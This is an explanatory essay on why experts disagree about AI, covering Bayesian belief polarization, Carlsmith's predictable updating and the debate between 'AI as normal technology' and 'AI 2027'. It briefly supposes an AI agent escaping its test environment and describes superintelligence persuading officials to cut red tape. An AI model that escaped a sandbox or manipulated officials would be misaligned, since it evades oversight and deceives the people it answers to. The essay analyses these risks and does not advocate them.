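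Two people who start with the same belief can move apart after seeing the same evidence if they use different likelihood ratios. For example, both might give a claim a 50% probability. One thinks an event is three times as probable if the claim is true, a ratio of 3, and the other thinks it is three times as probable if the claim is false, a ratio of 1/3. If the event happens and both apply Bayes's rule correctly, the first will move to 75% and the second to 25%.

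*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) uses an unfinished game of chess to show how two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Smith and Jones have left their board, and Alice and Bob walk past and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is better.

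With some simple numbers, this produces the example above. Suppose the better player is always ahead, Alice is 75% sure that Smith has white, and Bob is 75% sure that Smith has black. For Alice, white's lead is three times as probable if Smith is the better player as it is if Smith is the worse one, while for Bob it is a third as probable. If both started at 50% that Smith is the better player, Alice ends at 75% and Bob at 25%.

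Jern and his colleagues worked out when the same evidence can move two people in opposite directions. They assumed that the two people agree about how the evidence comes about and differ only in their starting credences. If everything they disagree about affects the evidence only through the claim itself, they must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions if they also disagree about something else that affects the evidence, such as the colour of the pieces. In simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, people with this extra disagreement moved in opposite directions and further apart in roughly 5 to 12% of cases. The probabilities weren't drawn from real disputes, so these figures don't measure how common such divergence is, but they do show that it doesn't require a very unusual set of beliefs.

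In a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that had been safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and the opponents more certain that it isn't. Psychologists usually attribute this to bias, but Jern and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have started with different ideas of a safe plant. The supporters may have thought that every plant breaks down sometimes and a safe one contains the damage, while the opponents may have thought that a safe plant wouldn't break down at all. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule this explanation out.

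An AI agent's escape from its test environment could also move two people in opposite directions. Someone who expects faults in any complicated machine may be mildly reassured if engineers quickly noticed and fixed the escape, while someone who thinks a safe agent would never try to escape would be alarmed that it did. To agree on which way the evidence points, they would need a shared background assumption, a belief other than the one in dispute that is needed to interpret the result. Experts on AI risk often lack one. They can more easily agree on which way the evidence points when the question is whether a model can write working software, since nobody thinks a working program is evidence that it can't.

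Jern and his colleagues also tested whether people behave this way. They showed 417 participants a chart of how common four invented diseases were, with the diseases split evenly into two classes, and asked which class a patient's disease belonged to. Participants then saw two contradictory test results. For one group, one result indicated the most common disease and the other indicated the rarest, which was in the other class. The result for the rarest disease was probably a mistake, so these participants should have become more confident in their first answer. Among those who first had to choose which test was right, 43% did, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that prompt, the most common response was to become less confident. Participants' starting beliefs affected how they read the results, roughly as Bayes's rule predicts, but many participants didn't follow the rule.

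### What a shared stream of evidence guarantees

Enough evidence might still reduce disagreement between people, even if a single event can increase it. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem to this effect in 1962. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarises it: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data."

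QuantEcon's textbook chapter *Merging of Opinions* describes two people who start with different credences and watch the same stream of observations indefinitely. If neither assigns zero probability to anything the other thinks possible, each can be certain that their forecasts of everything still to come will converge.

QuantEcon also simulates two people learning about a coin, to show that people can nearly agree about what will happen next long before they agree about everything. At the start, a sceptic expects heads on 11% of tosses and an optimist expects 89%. The true rate is 65%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are about a percentage point apart, but the probabilities they give to some claims about the long run, such as that the true rate is above roughly 64%, still differ by 23 points.

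The condition about zeros matters because zero odds stay at zero whatever you multiply them by. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it's 60%, no number of tosses will move either of them. Few AI experts are absolutely certain of anything, so this condition probably holds for most of them. The requirement for "enough common data" is harder to meet. The theorem puts no limit on how long collecting the data may take, and the arrival of one capability may supply only a few independent observations. Two people who disagree about whether AI will take over will eventually agree if they survive to see the outcome, but too late for their agreement to be much use.

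The theorem also guarantees agreement only about what people will observe, and they may still disagree about what explains those observations. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that this disagreement can be large even when people are only slightly unsure what their observations mean.

Their main example concerns abstract signals, but it works equally well with safety tests. Suppose Ruth and Omar want to know whether a kind of AI system is trustworthy. Ruth initially thinks there is a 33% chance that it is, and Omar thinks there is a 67% chance. Ruth expects a trustworthy system to pass very close to 90% of tests and an untrustworthy one to pass very close to 10%. Omar expects pass rates very close to 95% and 5%. Both also allow a tiny chance that the tests reveal nothing, in which case any pass rate is possible.

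Before the testing began, Ruth and Omar were each nearly sure that they would learn the truth and the other wouldn't. After thousands of tests, the system has passed 90% of them. Ruth expected this rate from a trustworthy system, so she becomes almost certain that the system is trustworthy. Omar didn't expect it from either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy system, so he can only conclude that the tests are uninformative, and he returns to his original 67%. Had the pass rate been 80%, both would have returned to their original estimates. Whatever the pass rate, they finish at least about 33 percentage points apart, even though by then they agree about how often the system will pass in future.

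A good result can make someone trust a test less. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a university president who hears that a certain journal prints only exceptional work. She is impressed by a candidate with three papers in it, and more impressed by one with five. But if a candidate had 2,000, she would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. Similarly, when a model gets a perfect score on a test that was supposed to be very hard, people can start to doubt that the test is hard.

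Small doubts don't always have this effect. Roughly speaking, agreement survives if people think that frequencies far from what they expect are extremely improbable, as they are on a bell curve. It can break down if people give those frequencies a higher probability. The paper also finds that a consensus may not last. Two people's credences can stay very close for a long time and then separate again, once there is enough evidence for the finer details of their assumptions to matter.

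This example does not meet the condition that people know how often each kind of system would produce each result. The condition clearly fails for AI risk, because nobody has a collection of trustworthy and untrustworthy superhuman systems from which to learn how often each kind passes. It nearly holds for many narrower questions, because the test is almost the same thing as the ability. For example, a model that passes a long series of realistic programming tasks can program.

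### People who have heard each other out

Blackwell and Dubins considered people who start with different credences and see the same evidence. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered people who start with the same credences and see different evidence. He proved that if their credences in a claim become common knowledge, those credences must be equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

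In one of Aumann's examples, two people have no idea how a coin is biased, and each privately tosses it once. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. The other gets tails and puts it at one third. When they tell each other these figures, without describing their evidence, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half.

Two people can each know what the other thinks and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely possibilities, which could be cards numbered 1 to 4. Someone draws a card, and Carla and Ned consider the claim that it's a 1 or a 4. Carla learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ned learns only whether it's the 4. If the card is the 1, Carla's credence in the claim is 50% and Ned's is 33%. Each can work out the other's credence without talking.

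Ned and Carla then tell each other their estimates. Ned says 33%, which makes it public that the card isn't the 4. Carla says she is still at 50%. Her unchanged estimate is evidence for Ned, because she would have dropped to zero after hearing his if the card had been the 3. He can therefore rule out the 3 as well, and he moves to 50%.

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson use Aumann's theorem to ask whether people who keep disagreeing are being honest. In a passage that Econlib quotes, they argue that someone's opinion sums up everything that person knows, so learning it should remove any difference that comes from having different information. They add that the theorem depends on strong assumptions.

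Those assumptions are hard to satisfy. According to Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Aumann left several of them unstated. For example, it must be common knowledge that both people started from the same credences and that both update by Bayes's rule. Aumann noted that people who respect each other often disagree heartily about probabilities. He thought this might count against the view that rational people differ only because they have different information, or it might just show that each suspects the other of systematic mistakes.

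Erdil and Kokotajlo publicly compared their credences in a software-only singularity, which is part of what Aumann's theorem requires. But they had no reason to think they had started from the same credence, since there is no record of past singularities to base one on. Some of the disagreement between AI experts comes from different information, because employees of the leading companies see models that outsiders don't. The theorem gives a good reason to expect conversation to reduce that part of the disagreement, but no reason to expect agreement between people whose starting credences differ.

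### Worry that you can see coming

In May 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what people should think before the evidence arrives. His essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argues that if you can foresee that seeing a more capable AI will make you more worried, you should be more worried now. He had noticed people becoming much more afraid of AI after they tried GPT-4, including some, like him, who had expected AI to improve.

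The argument follows from the laws of probability. Suppose a capability may or may not arrive. Your credence in some danger should then be:

(chance it arrives × danger if it arrives) + (chance it doesn't × danger if it doesn't)

If you follow Bayes's rule, your credence in the danger once the capability has arrived will be the credence you now give to the danger if the capability arrives. The same holds if the capability doesn't arrive. Your present credence must therefore equal your expected future credence, which is the average of the credences you may hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each.

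In Carlsmith's example, you are 80% sure that GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time, will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If you say 10% today because GPT-6 is far away and doesn't feel real, you are inconsistent.

The rule also limits how far you can expect your credence to rise. If you are at 10% and think there is a 60% chance that you'll end up at 20%, your expected future credence is at least 12%, above the 10% the rule allows. The chance that your credence will ever grow to *x* times its present size can't be more than 1 in *x*. Someone at 1% should see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

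Carlsmith applied this to himself. In 2021 he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied that if such AI arrived, he would put the risk at only about 8%. He realised he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He also discusses the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at 1 in 5 million and later called even that too generous. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 5 million should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that they will ever see evidence that raises their estimate to 0.2%.

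A rational person can still predict which way their credence will probably move, as long as the possible changes average out to zero. Lewis (2023) explains why in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. If you think Emmanuel Macron has a 60% chance of winning an election, you should expect the next piece of news to favour him. For example, there might be a two-thirds chance that it raises your estimate to 63% and a one-third chance that it lowers it to 54%, which still averages 60%. For the same reason, anyone who forecasts whether a war will start by a certain date should usually expect to lower their estimate a little each week.

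Someone who thinks AI is probably safe may expect to become more worried before relaxing. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with an example about a boat on a river. You are 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead, and if there is, you have a 10% chance of dying, so your risk is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. You will probably find no sign, and your credence in dying will then rise to 10%. If you expect AGI but think that it will probably turn out well, you are in much the same position. But the rise should be small, and a jump to 50% when you find no sign would be inconsistent with your earlier estimates.

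You also need to trust your future self. A person with a phobia of flying may know that they will feel sure of a crash once they are on the plane, but that shouldn't make them think a crash is more likely today. Carlsmith recognises this, but he trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen much more by then. A sceptic could reply that people tend to overreact to impressive demonstrations, and the mathematics can't settle whether they do.

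The rule's most important limit is that it describes someone who has already worked out what every possible observation would show, and real people haven't. Someone who meets a new argument, or spots a mistake in an old one, may need to change their credence by far more than the rule would have allowed them to expect. Carlsmith advises them to say "oops" and move to the better credence. So if someone becomes much more worried after an unsurprising capability arrives, something was wrong with either their old credence or their new one, but the change doesn't show which.

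A pattern that is obvious in hindsight may have been invisible to forecasters at the time. Professional economic forecasters make errors that their own earlier revisions could have predicted. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) suggests that they make these errors because they don't know the process that generates the data, not because they are careless. Bayesians who had to learn the slow-moving features of that process would make the same kinds of error. If AI forecasters are still learning how fast AI improves, they are in a similar position, and several years of overly cautious forecasts are weaker evidence of irrationality than they seem.

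The rule about expected credences also limits rational polarization. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst says it makes predictable polarization irrational whatever people's background beliefs, though he goes on to reject the standard assumptions behind the rule. The rule still allows Alice and Bob to be sure that they will disagree. Before they see the chessboard, both think white and black are equally likely to be ahead, so neither can predict which way their own opinion will move. But they know that whichever side is winning, one of them will go to 75% and the other to 25%.

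The arrival of a capability that both people expected can do very little to close the gap between them. Suppose the sceptic at 1% and the worrier at 50% both gave a 95% chance that some capability would arrive. Once it does, the sceptic's credence can rise to at most 1% divided by 0.95, or about 1.05%. By the same reasoning, the worrier's can fall no lower than about 47%. A capability that at least one of them had thought unlikely could narrow the gap more.

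## Reading the same results through different background assumptions

Alice and Bob drew opposite conclusions from one chess position because they differed over one background assumption, which colour Smith was playing. Experts on AI differ over many assumptions at once and don't state all of them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to split opinions about AI from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and premises. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 76% relied on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Speakers stated over 90% of their factual claims but left out about a third of their causal claims. The models had to infer the missing premises, so the figures are approximate.

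The convergence argument's second premise is that experts will agree on what a capability's arrival shows. They can agree only if they share enough of these background assumptions.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a physical theory rarely predicts anything by itself. To predict where Uranus will be next March, you need more than Newton's law of gravity. You also have to assume that you know the masses of the Sun and the planets, that nothing else is pulling on Uranus, and that your telescope is accurate. If Uranus turns up somewhere else, the law or at least one of your assumptions is wrong, but you can't tell which from the observation alone. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call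 the combined idea the Duhem–Quine thesis.

By the 1840s Uranus was clearly not where Newton's law predicted it should be. Astronomers could have concluded that the law was wrong, but Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each attributed the discrepancy to an unseen planet. Le Verrier calculated where that planet should be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle searched there from Berlin and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted spot.

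Mercury's orbit also differs from what Newton's law predicts, because the point at which the planet comes closest to the Sun moves slightly too fast. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter as the cause. Astronomers named the missing planet Vulcan, and several reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. The error this time was in Newton's law, as Albert Einstein showed in 1915 when his general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

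Le Verrier used the same defence both times, and in 1859 nobody could have known that it would fail. The philosopher Imre Lakatos later argued that scientists could reasonably protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it, provided that the change predicted something new and at least some of the new predictions came true. Neptune met this standard within weeks. Vulcan was a respectable idea at first because it also predicted where a planet should be, but astronomers searched repeatedly and found nothing. Someone could have replied that Vulcan was too faint to see, but that would have failed Lakatos's test because it saved Newton's law without predicting anything astronomers could check.

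Lakatos's test can be slow. More than fifty years passed between Le Verrier's proposal and Einstein's explanation, and for much of that time reasonable astronomers could disagree about what Mercury's orbit showed.

### Two routes from capability to effect

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as normal technology" and Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* are probably the two best-known accounts of where AI is heading, and both start from rapidly improving systems.

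In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe four steps between a capability and its effects. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products with it. People and firms then decide to use the products, and use spreads through society as organisations, laws and habits change to suit it. Each step can happen only so fast. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Electricity's benefits barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

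Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but their progress took over two decades because safety limited how quickly unreliable cars could gain practice on real roads.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues predict in *AI 2027* (2025) that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They expect AI companies to reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Alexander explained the team's differences with Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Most of the team's argument depends on adoption by AI companies, governments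 and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories hardly affects the argument. Superintelligence can then help the companies get past the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

Suppose a company releases a model that is much better at writing software. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with Kokotajlo and Alexander on every test score and still disagree about what the model shows. Narayanan and Kapoor would see an improvement in the first step, with the slow steps still to come, while Kokotajlo and Alexander would see a speedup in the process that drives everything else.

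### Why a new model shouldn't change your mind, and when it should

Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers not to judge their thesis by the latest model, good or bad, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep improving rapidly. A breakthrough is therefore roughly as likely on their view as on that of *AI 2027*. If, for example, the chance is 90% on their view and 95% on that of *AI 2027*, someone who thought the two views equally likely should move only from 50% to 51% in favour of *AI 2027* after a breakthrough.

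But in a footnote to the same post, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. A breakthrough that makes self-improvement more likely should therefore count against the thesis. Suppose a reader thinks the thesis has a 60% chance of being wrong with self-improvement and a 20% chance without it. If a breakthrough raises her estimate of the chance of self-improvement from 20% to 40%, her estimate of the chance that the thesis is wrong should rise from 28% to 36%.

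So the advice to ignore breakthroughs is good for some of them and bad for others. A system that does better on law exams is little evidence about whether AI can take over AI research, but one that plans and runs useful AI experiments by itself is considerable evidence, even if no business outside the AI industry uses it yet.

### How fast is AI spreading?

Data on adoption should help more, because the two camps disagree about diffusion, which researchers can measure. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor reported in September 2025 that each camp seemed to be growing more certain of its interpretation as the data came in. The two camps cite figures, mostly from 2023 to 2025, that measure different things.

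| Measure | Figure | Suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults using generative AI | 40% within two years, against 20% within three years for personal computers | fast | how often they use it, and the high price of a computer |
| US work hours involving generative AI | 0.5–3.5% | slow | how much each hour of use is worth |
| ChatGPT's early growth | 100 million users in about two months | fast | whether people stayed or changed how they work |
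| ChatGPT users choosing a "thinking" model on a given day | under 1%, almost a year after release | slow | all other use of ChatGPT |
| Doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions | 76% | fast | doctors who don't use language models |
| Doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis | 11% in 2023, 12% in 2024 | slow | other clinical uses |
| US government employees using AI at least several times a week | 51% | fast | what they use it for |

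Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they look. Alexander used the 76% to show how quickly doctors had taken up AI, but a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post noted that the survey covered only doctors who already used language models. Use of "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, may have been low more because people had to pick them from a menu than because habits change slowly. OpenAI removed that obstacle with a single release, GPT-5, which chose the model automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that use then rose dramatically.

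Alexander doesn't think hours of use are the right measure. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, but few people would call it unimportant. He prefers to measure how much people pay for AI. His colleagues Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead have since used AI companies' revenue as one way to forecast when AI will automate coding (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor think much of this evidence shows deployment, which is being mistaken for diffusion. A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people still have to learn what it is good for and rearrange their work around it. Two months of data on ChatGPT can't show whether that process has become faster. Narayanan and Kapoor used to attribute the impression that AI spreads so quickly to a cognitive bias, because people tend to think the change they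 are living through is the biggest. They now think AI really does differ from earlier technologies. Computers and internet access reached people gradually as prices fell, whereas AI users can get each new capability immediately and have to keep deciding whether to use it.

Both sides could become more certain if a new survey found that twice as many office workers use AI as a year ago, but that most use it for a few minutes a day. Someone who thinks casual use leads to deeper use would conclude that AI is spreading at record speed, while someone who thinks reorganising work was always the slow part would conclude that little has changed. These conclusions depend on background assumptions about how casual use relates to later change, which the survey doesn't test. A survey that followed the same firms for several years and recorded which ones had reorganised would test them.

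Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people disagree even about things they can observe, such as the speed of diffusion, whereas Koçak and colleagues found that opponents on the podcast rarely disagreed about current facts. On whether AI threatens humanity, for example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Both can be true, because Alexander doesn't deny that AI took up few work hours in 2024, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that 40% of adults had used it. They disagree about whether such facts amount to fast diffusion.

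Part of that dispute goes away once you specify which effect of diffusion you mean. Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, such as a hospital that spends months deciding whether to buy a tool for predicting sepsis, while its doctors type their treatment plans into a chatbot without asking anyone. He thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. They may well do so for AI research, where a few companies are enough, but a country's productivity depends on what most firms do. Another reader of his post suggested that, for safety, the important measure is how long people take to hand real processes over to AI agents once suitable agents exist. None of the figures in the table measures this delay. That reader still has to sign documents in pen and fax them, four decades after the recipients began using email.

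The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the normal-technology account of jobs but not its account of danger. A May 2026 reply in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explained that the two accounts rest on different arguments. The argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion. Attackers don't need to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, so the argument about misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. Even perfect evidence that businesses adopt AI slowly would therefore support only the argument about jobs.

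### Whether the thesis can be refuted

Alexander also argued against the idea of speed limits. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so the two decades self-driving cars needed can't reflect a fixed limit on how fast anything can learn. He thinks self-driving cars took so long because AI needs far more examples than people do, which could change. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will probably take over AI research gradually, but said a gradual process can still be extremely fast.

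Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they thought he had mostly talked past them. They said recursive self-improvement was a crux for him but not for them, because an AI system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They had also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander answered that there was no reason to expect evolution to have made humans as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never tied human ability to biology, since people also get better by using better tools, including AI.

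They attribute such misunderstandings to each side's worldview, in which assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence support one another. The explanation fits this exchange fairly well, but it can become an excuse, because anyone who dislikes a criticism can say the critic is reading them through the wrong worldview.

Whether evidence could refute the thesis depends on the version. Narayanan and Kapoor describe its core as a causal framework that many readers find almost tautological, and they say it doesn't depend on any specific impact. That version is nearly impossible to refute, because almost any outcome is compatible with the claim that AI affects society through deployment and that people have some control over how this happens.

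One critic, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), thinks in *AI is not a normal technology* that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can come to do everything a human can, but better. In his view, there will be some jobs left for people unless it can. He thinks AI could eventually learn any task, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing it and then train a model on the recordings. This turns a dispute about society into one about capability, which the arrival of the capability could settle. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this framing, because they allow in their essay that AI might one day automate every task people do now, yet still expect people to find new ones.

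Other writers disagree about whether "normal" is the right word. The education writer Watters (2026) questions it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* and sees a marked change in rhetoric from Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*. The historian of technology Vinsel (2026) accepts it in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* and says people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

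Narayanan and Kapoor have made more specific claims that could be proved wrong. A tournament between AI systems and trained teams could refute their prediction about forecasting. A commenter in *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This test has a deadline, though people could argue over what counts as "fairly general-purpose", as they do with AGI.

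Narayanan and Kapoor are also building a system to warn people when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work. They say their claims about other barriers will face a much more severe test once agents reach those thresholds. Before then, a lack of change could be due to weak agents or slow institutions, but afterward only slow institutions could explain it. The test of their thesis therefore begins when the capability arrives, and it could take years.

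*AI 2027* has a similar weakness. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, say they worked hard to fill the scenario with concrete, falsifiable predictions, and they have graded the ones for 2025 themselves. But 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AGI, and their median estimates were later, so if nothing dramatic happens in 2027, they can move the date and keep the theory. One delay would be reasonable, but a series of delays would look bad under Lakatos's test unless each new version also predicted something that then came true.

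### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop and looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future, but to their surprise they found none. That November, the two teams published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with eleven points of agreement.

They agree that AI will broadly be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if people built and deployed it within the next decade. The normal-technology view would then have failed or stopped being useful, according to the statement. This is the clearest condition Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted for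 refuting their view. But they don't think a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They expect it to require long experience in the real world, and if it came slowly that way, their framework might still be helpful.

The agreement extends to policy. Both teams say that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not run critical infrastructure by themselves. Both want independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and both think that a secret burst of self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous. They disagree about how to handle much stronger systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can manage a system whose goals are wrong, while *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

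The two teams also made joint forecasts, and events in 2026 have already tested a few. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat the best humans on all the main benchmarks of the time, perhaps even ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on that test, on the setup adapted for it, a year after the statement. Their forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 looks less successful, because OpenAI's agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. You could defend the forecast by saying that mathematics isn't science, or that the agents had started from Buckmaster's idea, but the results are plainly ahead of what either team expected.

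An event that neither side predicted is weak evidence about which side is right. If both gave it the same low probability, the likelihood ratio between their views is 1. The mathematical results of 2026 could therefore surprise everyone and barely change this disagreement. To separate the two views, researchers need measures for which they predict different results, and both teams have said they want to develop such measures.

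### The second half of 2026

Self-improvement is the most likely place to find such a result, and Narayanan and Kapoor have been paying it more attention. In September 2025 they said that they hardly discussed it and that the AI community was nowhere close to it. In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that their framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, perhaps through self-improvement (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He took that possibility seriously but was not "losing sleep over it", and he thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

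Both camps published again on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic to calculate that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%. They all now thought that, without a deliberate slowdown, an AI company would probably have a system in 2027 that it would rather keep than its entire human research staff.

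Their model had failed, and they then faced Duhem's problem of deciding which part to change. They considered changing some of its numbers or its structure but could not reach a strong conclusion. The failure did not make them doubt the theory behind the model, which seems fair in this case because AI was speeding up its own development even more than they had predicted. Their revised forecast also passes the first half of Lakatos's test, because it predicts something new and should soon prove right or wrong.

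In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will study the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. They still think these bottlenecks, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how fast society changes. But they also plan to measure progress towards self-improvement, and expect a different result from the one Lifland and his colleagues expect. In their view, AI has improved quickly at tasks with answers that are easy to check, and the gap between its performance on these and on open-ended tasks, such as deciding what research is worth doing, is growing. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

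Here the two camps do expect different things in the near term. If agents are still writing papers that reviewers reject at the end of 2027, Lifland and his colleagues will have to explain why their forecast failed. If agents are running whole research programmes by then, Kapoor and his colleagues will have been wrong about how AI improves. They could still be right that the rest of society will take decades to catch up, but there would be little evidence on that yet.

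## What follows for the economy once AI is capable

Suppose that by 2030 AI agents can run whole research programmes, and every expert accepts this. Two economists might still disagree about whether the US economy will then grow by 3% or 10% a year. If both had expected the agents all along, the agents' arrival is not evidence for either forecast. But if they disagreed about growth only because one thought such agents were decades away, the arrival should resolve their disagreement.

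The convergence argument's third premise, that a capability's arrival provides evidence about what the experts dispute, therefore holds for only one of these two disagreements. Researchers can tell the two apart by asking for conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of one thing assuming another has happened.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

Between October 2025 and February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The paper mostly combines the company staff and policy researchers as 52 "AI experts". The survey took participants eight hours on average.

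Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The scenarios did not specify how widely people would use AI.

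On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. These are the median forecasts for the United States if the rapid scenario happens:

| | Latest figure | Economists, 2030 | AI experts, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59.1% | 60% | 55% | 54% |
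| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

These would be big changes, but the United States has seen similar figures before. Growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and the richest 10% last held 80% of the wealth in the late 1930s. Without assuming a particular scenario, the median economist expected 2.5% growth in both 2030 and 2050, barely above the recent rate.

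In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, followed by an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. AI experts were more optimistic about growth but more pessimistic about who would benefit. In the rapid scenario, they expected workers' share of economic output to fall from 55% to 40% by 2050, while economists expected it to fall to 45%.

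### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

The forecasts for 2030 growth are spread out for several reasons. Economists may be unsure how fast AI will progress, and unsure what the economy will do even if they knew. They may also disagree with each other about either of these. Karger and colleagues separated these causes with the law of total variance. Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean. If you sort outcomes into groups, the law is:

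total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the groups' means

For this calculation, the researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one group and kept the rapid scenario as the other. They then split each of the two parts of the sum into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement between them.

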